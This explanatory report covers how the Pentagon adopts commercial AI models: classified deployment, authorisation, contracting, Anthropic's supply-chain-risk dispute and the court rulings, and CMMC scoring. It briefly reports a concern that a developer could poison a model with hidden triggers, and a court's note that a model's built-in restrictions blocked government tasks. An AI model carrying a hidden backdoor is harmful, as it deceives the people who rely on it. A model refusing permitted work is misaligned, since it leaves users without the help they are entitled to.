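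| 6 | Classified information up to secret | Claude through Palantir; the May 2026 agreements |
| 7 | Top secret and other highly restricted information | The May 2026 agreements |

In May 2026, Pentagon AI official Andrew Mapes said the department planned to extend GenAI.mil from Level 5 to Levels 6 and 7, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Breaking Defense notes that Level 7 is only a semi-official term.

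An Impact Level applies to the cloud system, so the same model can run at Level 5 in one data centre and Level 6 in another. At Level 5, a company can adapt much of what it already sells to civilian agencies. The step from Level 5 to Level 6 is the hardest for a commercial company because it requires moving to a separate secret network run by cleared staff.

Separation also limits computing power. A secret network can use only the chips installed inside it, whereas the developer of a public chatbot can shift work to spare chips in another data centre when demand rises. Michael said secret and top secret work needs a cloud cut off from other systems and built for the Pentagon alone, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Partly for this reason, the Pentagon asked Congress for close to $30 billion for supercomputers and other computing infrastructure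 in fiscal 2027.

### How a model gets permission to run

Before a system can handle real data on a military network, a senior official must formally accept the risk of running it by signing an authorisation to operate. Usually, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network infrastructure, first approves a company's cloud service for a given Impact Level. The office that wants to use the service then seeks authorisation for its own system, and can rely on the agency's approval for matters such as building security.

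For the second layer, the office lists the security measures the system needs, puts them in place and has assessors test them. The assessors record any weaknesses, and the office writes a plan to fix them. The authorising official can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse it. Approval traditionally lasts up to three years, with monitoring during that time, but a major change to the system can require a new review. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a replacement for this process that relies more on automation and continuous monitoring.

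An authorisation covers the security of the system, such as who can log in and whether data can leak out, but not whether the model's answers are correct. A chatbot that invents facts could run on an authorised system, so its users also need to test it on their own tasks.

A model typically reaches an isolated network in these steps:

1. The developer packages the model weights with the software that runs them, and removes any feature that needs to contact the company's servers.
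2. Security staff scan the files for malicious code and check that nobody has altered them since the developer signed them.
3. Cleared staff carry the files across on approved storage devices, or send them through a guarded link that lets data in but not out.
4. The cloud provider installs the model and connects it to the network's user accounts and activity logs.
5. Assessors and users test the installed version, and the authorising official decides whether it can go into service.

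Updates go through much the same process. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told a court that the company cannot replace a model on a classified system by itself. Anthropic prepares a new version, and the cloud provider and Pentagon security reviewers inspect it. The old version stays in service until the customer confirms that the new one works as expected.

These checks make tampering harder, but they also delay updates and fixes. A developer can correct a fault in its public chatbot within hours, but on an isolated network the same correction must first go through transfer, inspection and approval. As a result, military users may be working with an older model than the one on their phones.

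A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that models are simple to swap. The security reviews take longer, as does rebuilding the tools and habits that users have developed around the old model. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office on classified networks takes months. In February 2026 the Pentagon allowed at most six months for the move away from Claude, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). About a tenth of the classified work was still waiting to be moved when that period ended.

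### Keeping secrets out of the model

A model trained on classified documents might repeat their contents to someone without the right clearance. Need-to-know rules would be very hard to enforce, because nobody can reliably trace which of the model's weights came from which document. The weights would also need protection as classified material.

Most secure systems avoid this by using retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents when it needs them. German gives the example of an analyst who covers Iraq and asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a library of reports that this analyst is allowed to read and passes the relevant extracts to the model with the question. The model answers from these extracts. Its weights do not change, and many systems delete the exchange when the session ends. If the analyst asks about secret sources in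 China, the search finds nothing, because the library contains no such reports.

The protection depends on the library's permissions being correct. If someone files a report in the wrong place, the system will retrieve it for people who should not see it, and will probably find it faster than a human reader would. An analyst could also combine several permitted reports into a conclusion more sensitive than any one of them. Older search systems have these problems too, but a model that can read thousands of pages in seconds makes them more serious.

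### What the company no longer sees

An AI developer can usually see how people use its models on its public service, and can investigate misuse, block accounts, read error reports and study conversations in which a model failed. On a classified network, the logs stay with the government and cleared staff at the companies that host the system. Ramasamy told the court that Anthropic cannot read military users' prompts, log in to change a model or shut it down during an operation.

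Anthropic repeated this to a federal appeals court in April 2026 and added that the Pentagon can test models before using them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). At an earlier hearing, the government did not dispute that the company cannot alter a deployed model. The government conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could update one without the Pentagon's consent, but said an audit was under way, S&P Global reported.

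The lack of a remote switch addresses only one of the Pentagon's worries. According to Fortune (2026), Michael has also suggested that a rogue developer could "poison the model", for example by training it to invent facts or ignore instructions. The developer could do this before delivery, and the harmful behaviour might appear only in rare circumstances that testers never try. The same risk applies to every supplier whose training the government cannot inspect, including the companies that replaced Anthropic.

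The company also finds its usage rules hard to enforce because it can no longer see how its model is used. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Compliance with the rules then depends on the customer's honesty and internal supervision.

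A company can recover some of this visibility by placing cleared employees with the customer. OpenAI said its February 2026 agreement keeps cleared staff involved and lets the company run its own safety systems. These employees can examine a fault where it occurs, but they cannot take the classified conversation back to colleagues at headquarters. They have to reproduce the problem with unclassified data or describe it without revealing anything classified.

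### Buying through prototype agreements

The Pentagon's four 2025 awards for these models were prototype agreements, a type of deal that US law calls an "other transaction", rather than ordinary procurement contracts. Congress created this route so that the Pentagon could work with companies that would refuse to sell under its normal rules.

To qualify, a prototype project must generally give a significant role to a company that does little traditional defence work, have only small businesses as main participants, or have private parties pay at least a third of the cost. A senior official can also approve an exception. Most federal procurement rules do not apply to qualifying projects. The company usually does not have to adopt government accounting methods or provide detailed cost data, and it can negotiate with the government over who owns the results.

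AI developers that build their models with private money care about control over ownership, and a quick deal suits their short release cycles. However, unlike under a normal contract, the standard defence cybersecurity clauses do not apply by default, so officials must write suitable security terms into each agreement. The rules on classified information still apply in full.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon opened in Silicon Valley in 2015, did much to spread this way of buying. It publishes a short description of a military problem, invites brief proposals from companies and aims to sign an agreement within 60 to 90 days. CDAO made the 2025 AI awards under its own purchasing authority but used the same kind of agreement.

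A prototype can lead to a larger production deal without a new competition if companies competed for the original agreement and the prototype met its goals. In 2018 the Pentagon planned a follow-on deal worth up to $950 million with REAN Cloud, which had moved some military software to commercial servers under a Defense Innovation Unit prototype. Oracle protested, and GAO upheld the complaint because the original agreement had not provided for follow-on production and the prototype was not finished.

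Many prototypes never lead to wider military use, so a company that wins a prototype agreement cannot assume that a lasting customer will follow. By the end of fiscal 2022, the Defense Innovation Unit had awarded about 360 prototype agreements, and 52 of its projects had led to wider use. The ratio of the two, 14%, understates the unit's success because many projects were still running and several companies often compete within one project.

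Funding is one of the main reasons successful prototypes can be slow to enter regular use. The Pentagon plans its budget about two years ahead, and Congress provides separate funds for research and for buying equipment, so a prototype that succeeds in six months can then wait two years for a budget line. The office that paid for the trial is often not the one that would use the product, so nobody may have planned to buy it. A system that worked in a demonstration may also need a new authorisation to operate before it can join a live network.

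Congress raised the Defense Innovation Unit's budget to nearly $1 billion for fiscal 2024, about five times the previous year's level. It is hard to tell how much that has helped. GAO reported in February 2025 that the unit could not properly assess its progress because it lacked a complete set of goals and measures. In another review that year, GAO found that the Pentagon's contracting data were too poor to track how many prototype agreements led to production.

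Frontier AI developers are better placed than most start-ups to survive the wait because they already have products, and revenue from commercial customers funds improvements. The Pentagon has also been able to expand the work without starting again. According to The Intercept, it amended the 2025 agreements to add new deliverables, and used follow-up deals with Google, OpenAI and xAI to bring the resulting tools onto classified networks. This was quick, but it left the public with little information about what the Pentagon was buying.

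### What the released contract papers show

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of these agreements through a freedom of information lawsuit. The government blacked out large parts, but the rest describes a much closer relationship than the sale of a software licence.

All four original agreements contain a clause on sharing information in both directions. The Pentagon can give the companies test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on its AI strategy. Google also agreed to provide classified and unclassified briefings on how adversaries use AI. Companies need staff with security clearances for exchanges like these, so the slow clearance process limits how much of the clause they can use.

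Engineers and policy experts from the companies also take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, places company engineers inside the military to help staff install and use OpenAI's system. These engineers can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in each region. The amendment's "System Oversight" section is entirely blacked out. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but this may mean little because The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on their classified deployments.

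The companies also agreed to forecast risks from their future models. The contracts' stated reason is that frontier developers have advanced methods for such forecasts and a clear view of what is coming next. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She said they had so far offered little evidence in their forecasts and favoured speculative dangers, such as an AI arms race, that suit their interests. She called for independent assessment instead.

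The companies know things that outsiders cannot, including what an unreleased model did in testing, and the Pentagon would be unwise to refuse that information. But it would be risky to treat it as a verdict on whether a product is safe to use, because a company that reports a serious flaw may lose a sale. The clause on strategy raises a similar problem, because the companies are advising the Pentagon on plans that will determine how much it buys from them.

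Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003 calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it rarely declines requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon say the text was a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the wording before signing.

The evidence does not settle whether the released text is the signed version. The lawsuit sought only final documents, and none of those released is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI. A separate paper shows that both sides signed a document numbered P00003 on 6 February, but its wording could have changed before they signed.

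Asking for fewer refusals is not unusual in itself. Public chatbots refuse to answer many questions about weapons or secret documents that are routine for a military analyst, and Anthropic advertised in 2025 that its government models refused less often when handling classified material. The disputed wording matters because it sets no visible limit on which refusals to remove.

### How much the military uses the models

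The Pentagon has published several usage figures for GenAI.mil, but they count different things and do not form a single growth curve. The platform passed one million users within two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives the most recent figure.

| Date | People | What the figure counts | Source |
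|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | AI users in the department | DefenseScoop |
| February 2026 | Over 1 million | Everyone who had used GenAI.mil | War Department |
| May 2026 | Over 1.3 million | Everyone who had used GenAI.mil | War Department |
| 12 June 2026 | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day", according to Michael | DefenseScoop |
| Late June 2026 | Over 1.6 million | Everyone who had used GenAI.mil | US Department of Defense |
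| September 2026 | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

Michael's claim of daily use is hard to believe, because it would mean that nearly everyone who had ever tried the platform was using it every day. The Pentagon's May announcement also reported "tens of millions" of prompts over five months, which is at most about 76 for each of the 1.3 million people, or fewer than four a week. The September figure is better evidence of regular use, because it covers a single week and amounts to more than half of the department's roughly 3.5 million people.

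Michael's main example of the benefits is a report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time, which he said AI can help finish in five. DefenseScoop quotes this as an illustration of what employees are discovering and gives no measurements to support it. Michael also said that 50,000 people had signed up for training and there was still a waiting list, so most users had probably started without training.

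Officials who use both government and commercial versions describe a wide gap between them. One told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home achieves as much as four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official could not call the model from other software, have it work inside an email inbox, or build agents. The Pentagon says its staff have created hundreds of thousands of agents, but it and the official may mean different things by the word. An agent on GenAI.mil can be a chatbot with saved instructions for one task, while commercial agents can operate other programs and carry out long jobs alone.

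The twelvefold difference is one anonymous person's estimate, but it fits what the Pentagon has released. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT arrived on GenAI.mil with chat, file uploads, projects and customised assistants, and that the Pentagon said more features would follow. Much of a modern model's value comes from its connections to other software, and each connection gives an attacker another way in, so security reviewers have good reason to approve them slowly.

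Michael gives a more positive account of the classified side, saying that Maven users like the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and find Grok far faster than both. He led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and has a clear interest in showing that the replacements work. He is also comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with whichever version of Claude was already installed, so users' preference for ChatGPT may be due as much to the age of the models as to who made them.

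## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over terms of use

By early 2026 Anthropic had met most of the requirements described so far. It had a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, and approval to handle unclassified Pentagon data up to Impact Level 5. Claude was also running on secret networks. But in March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers defence systems, which lets the Pentagon exclude its products. The finding arose from a dispute over what the military could do with Claude, not from a leak, a foreign investor or a failed inspection. Judge Rita Lin set out much of the evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

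### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than those for the public, and allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" (some reports say "all lawful purposes"). Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" wording in every AI services contract.

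The Pentagon said in February that it had no interest in using AI for either purpose. The disagreement was therefore about who sets the limit. Existing law gives the government considerable discretion. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, and the department can rewrite it. Agencies can also buy Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much cheaper to use them to profile millions of people. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that current law does not protect Americans from this kind of surveillance.

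Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. His objection on weapons was more practical, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare given the possible consequences of a mistake.

### From negotiation to exclusion

Amodei and Michael traded draft contract language from December 2025 to early March 2026. Two episodes damaged the Pentagon's trust. In one, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions.

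In the second episode, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the court press reports that identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

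Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that the military could not do without it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

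At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth told his department to designate the company. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. Both gave the Pentagon about six months to phase out Claude.

Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum afterwards, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

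### OpenAI's agreement of 27 February

Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said it had kept three limits, under which its models would not carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as scoring citizens' behaviour.

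The contract language that OpenAI published barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI said in early March that it and the Pentagon had added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

In an internal memorandum that leaked to the press, Amodei called the safeguards of OpenAI, a direct competitor, "safety theater". The two companies said they wanted much the same things, but Anthropic wanted the contract to ban uses it opposed even if the law permitted them. OpenAI relied mostly on current law, its own safety systems and security-cleared staff working with the customer. Outsiders cannot judge how much control that gives OpenAI, because the government blacked out the oversight section of the released contract.

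### Why the case went to two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Congress wrote the first in 2010 out of concern that foreign powers could tamper with military technology through a global supply chain. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly and has its own procedure for judicial review. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes both the definition and the procedure.

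| | Section 3252 (2010 law) | Section 4713 (2018 law) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious additions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
| Where a company can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
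| Final ruling so far | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Congress allowed only the federal appeals court in Washington to hear challenges under the 2018 law, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March.

The early rulings differed. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict.

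### The San Francisco ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. It abandoned that argument after the company gave undisputed evidence that it could not access a model once the military had installed it. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

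That left the possibility of Anthropic secretly corrupting a future version, but Lin found nothing to suggest that it would. She read the 2010 law as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, which does not include a supplier openly insisting on its contract terms.

The Pentagon also failed to follow the required procedure. The law required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure would work and to explain this to Congress, but his letters contained no such discussion. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the department used one by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

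Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Pentagon had worked with the two prohibitions for about two years without calling them a security risk, but Michael complained in his memorandum about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also pointed to Michael's friendly email of 4 March, and to later talks between the White House and Anthropic about using the company's Mythos model.

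The judge held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before acting. The government admitted that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Four weeks later the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

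On the central question, the majority said a company does not have to intend harm to count as a supply chain risk under the 2018 law. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant. On that reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the product to deny a function, however good its reasons.

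Anthropic replied that it had no remote switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one indefinitely. The judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The best-documented example is weaker than this suggests, because it involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

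On the remaining arguments, Bot Mutiny reports that the majority accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. The majority also found that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic later received the evidence, replied and lost. The judges agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

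Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, and she argued that these neighbouring terms narrow its meaning to deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Under that reading, the law would not cover honest enforcement of a published restriction. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking designation as a threat.

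The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, and the appeals court majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. The courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive, and there is evidence for both views. Hegseth made his ultimatum conditional on the contract term, which supports the majority. The wider measures, which the appeals court was not reviewing, fit Lin's conclusion better. A dispute over military contracts does not explain why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude.

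The majority's reading of "manipulate" is harder to defend because it has no obvious limit. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI runs its own safety systems under its arrangement, and these could interfere with a military task more directly than a written prohibition. The law still requires a finding that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. If judges defer heavily to the Pentagon on those points, a supplier's protection depends mostly on the restraint of whoever is defence secretary.

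### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defence secretary almost unlimited power over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that one is likely here. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though Henderson's dissent gives the other judges a developed argument to consider. The case was still open in November, and the docket showed no settlement.

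For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from work that contractors do for it. Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans, so civilian agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may use it in unrelated business.

### The case for each side

A military needs to know before an operation what its tools will do. Terms such as "mass surveillance" and "autonomous warfare" can be hard to apply, even if they look clear in a contract. For example, a missile-defence system may have only seconds to fire at an incoming aircraft with a crew on board, and a search for foreign agents may cover the phone records of millions of Americans. If the supplier and the commander disagree about such a case, the commander cannot wait for lawyers. By Michael's account, Anthropic expected a call in these circumstances.

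There is also a democratic argument. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but neither voters nor Congress chose Anthropic's executives. A supplier that controls an essential technology could use its terms of use to make military policy. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the court's majority as saying that balancing the competing risks is the job of the president and the defence secretary.

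Anthropic could neither switch Claude off nor see whether users obeyed the terms, so the risk of losing the model mid-operation was smaller than it sounds. The prohibitions were only contractual, and a breach would have led to an argument or a lawsuit afterwards. The more realistic risks were that Claude would unexpectedly refuse a task because of its training, or that Anthropic would decline to supply the next version. Testing can reduce the risk of unexpected refusals, and having a second supplier reduces both risks.

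Anthropic's best argument is that a company has good reason not to sell a model for choosing human targets if its own tests have found the model unreliable for that purpose. Anthropic stated its limits openly, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon could have accepted the offer and bought an unrestricted model elsewhere.

Treating the refusal as a security threat may also make the military less safe. Companies will probably tell the Pentagon about fewer faults if raising a concern could get them designated a threat and keeping quiet wins them the contract.

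The Pentagon could not have removed Claude just by ending its own agreement with Anthropic, because other contractors had built the model into their products. Lin replied to this objection that ordinary procurement rules can also cover subcontractors. However, the rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include the standard version of Claude. A clause in each main contract could have covered those products. Adding these clauses would have taken longer than a designation, but would not have labelled an American company a danger to national security.

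### What other contractors fear

Commercial software licences often restrict how customers may use a product. CCIA worries that the D.C. Circuit has made such terms dangerous for anyone selling to the Pentagon, because enforcing a restriction that officials dislike could now count as a supply chain risk. It argues that the ruling turns a defence against malicious foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA is not neutral, having joined three other trade associations in a brief supporting Anthropic.

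The uncertainty also affects companies that merely use Claude. A contractor's engineers may have used it to write part of a product months before the designation, and trade associations told Lin's court that their members had no clear guidance on what to do about such work. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The law does not require them to stop entirely, but a cautious company may find doing so cheaper than proving that Claude was not used in its military work.

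The case adds a risk for AI developers considering defence work for the first time, and no clearance or security audit can remove it. A company may spend 18 months qualifying and then lose the business because a new defence secretary wants different terms. It could also lose commercial customers nervous about the label. Large suppliers can absorb that risk more easily than start-ups, and companies with few objections to military uses will worry about it least.

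### The cost of replacing Claude

Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract.

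These figures are Anthropic's own forecasts, and they assume that all the bans take effect. Lin's injunction stopped most of the bans within a month. The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, but Lin gave the reports little weight because the injunction was already protecting the company by then.

The government has published no estimate of its own costs. Its agencies had to find replacements quickly. The Treasury, the State Department and others began cutting off Claude within days of Trump's order, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Claude. But news reports in April, cited in Lin's ruling, said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos.

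The Pentagon missed its own six-month deadline for moving classified work off Claude. On 10 September Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the work on Palantir's systems had moved months earlier and that he expected to finish the rest by the end of the month.

Michael also said that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, because the lead in AI changes hands so often that any one supplier may fall behind. Relying on one model also made the dispute more serious than it needed to be. With three interchangeable models on the network, the Pentagon could have given the disputed tasks to another supplier and used Claude for the rest. Now that it has several models, it would find it harder to argue that one company's refusal endangers operations.

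Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon less if they all refuse the same thing. Hegseth's order on contract wording is meant to prevent that, but it applies to companies, not to the people who build the models.

### Staff opposition to military work

Employees had forced an AI company to change its military work before. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. When staff learned of the contract in 2018, several thousand signed a letter asking the company to cancel it and promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

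The effect did not last. Other companies took over the work, and Maven grew into the Palantir system on which the military later ran Claude. Google removed the pledge on weapons in February 2025 and signed its agreement with the Pentagon that July.

The protests of 2026 were narrower than those of 2018, when protesters wanted Google out of the business of war altogether. In late February 2026, more than 100 Google employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for limits like Anthropic's. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which urged their leaders to refuse the same two uses. Both letters left room for most military work.

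A group of OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities. In a San Francisco court, 38 people working on AI at major companies argued that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. The employees' support for Anthropic is more persuasive because their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

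The letters did not stop either company from joining the Pentagon's classified networks. Google's staff had more leverage in 2018, when the contract was small and AI researchers were scarce enough for a few resignations to matter. By 2026 several rivals were ready to take any work that one company refused, and the government had shown that it could penalise a company for refusing.

Staff can affect a company's readiness by leaving or by declining to work on military projects. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Losing someone with a security clearance is more disruptive, because the replacement may have to wait for one. A few resignations from a small cleared team could delay a classified project by most of a year.

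## Security rules attached to defence contracts

Defence contracts include clauses on how a supplier must protect information. Through these clauses, the Pentagon can set security standards for companies it has no power to regulate directly. A company that wants the work has to accept the terms and pass them on to subcontractors who will handle the same information. These clauses are separate from the one Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over, which covered what the military may do with a model.

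The largest scheme of this kind is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether suppliers follow the cybersecurity rules in their contracts. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to build on such schemes to protect the AI it buys. Seven months later the Pentagon suspended the part of CMMC that relies on outside assessors, saying it cost small companies too much.

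### Why the Pentagon wanted proof

Since 2017, US defence contractors that hold controlled unclassified information have had to follow security controls written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For eight years, the government mostly relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. When the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022, all ten were breaking the rules.

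In the defence act for fiscal 2020, Congress ordered a consistent way to improve contractors' cybersecurity. The Pentagon issued an interim rule in September 2020 and announced a simpler version, CMMC 2.0, in November 2021, as the Federal Register (2024) records. It finalised the programme in 2024 and published the rule that put it into contracts in September 2025. CMMC has three levels:

| Level | Information the supplier handles | Controls | Who checks |
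|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information not meant for the public | 15 basic measures | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 NIST controls | The supplier or an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information in programmes that skilled attackers are likely to target | The same 110 and 24 more | Pentagon assessors, every three years |

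The 110 controls cover matters such as who can log in, how the company encrypts files, how quickly it repairs software flaws and whether it escorts visitors. In a self-assessment, the company's staff judge whether each control is in place. An outside assessor reads the company's policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests some of the measures. At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies.

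### How a supplier passes or fails

A supplier at Level 2 starts with 110 points and loses 1, 3 or 5 points for each control it has not fully put in place, depending on how much damage the gap could do. Of the 110 controls, 44 can cost up to 5 points, 14 cost 3 points and 51 cost 1 point. The remaining control, a written security plan, has no point value because an assessment cannot go ahead without one. A supplier with a plan and nothing else would score

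110 − (44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1) = 110 − 313 = −203.

Suppliers must meet every control to get final certification. A supplier with at least 88 points, or 80% of the maximum, can get conditional certification and 180 days to meet the remaining controls. It can generally postpone only 1-point controls, with an exception for encryption that works but has not passed the government's validation tests. A few 1-point controls, including escorting visitors, must be in place from the start.

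A hypothetical start-up adapts language models to answer questions about Navy repair manuals, which are controlled information. Its assessment finds five gaps:

| Gap | Points lost | Can the repair wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody scans the network for known weaknesses | 5 | No |
| Only administrators and remote users need a second proof of identity to log in | 3 | No |
| The encryption lacks government validation | 3 | Yes, by exception |
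| The company has never rehearsed its response to an attack | 1 | Yes |
| Unattended screens do not lock | 1 | Yes |

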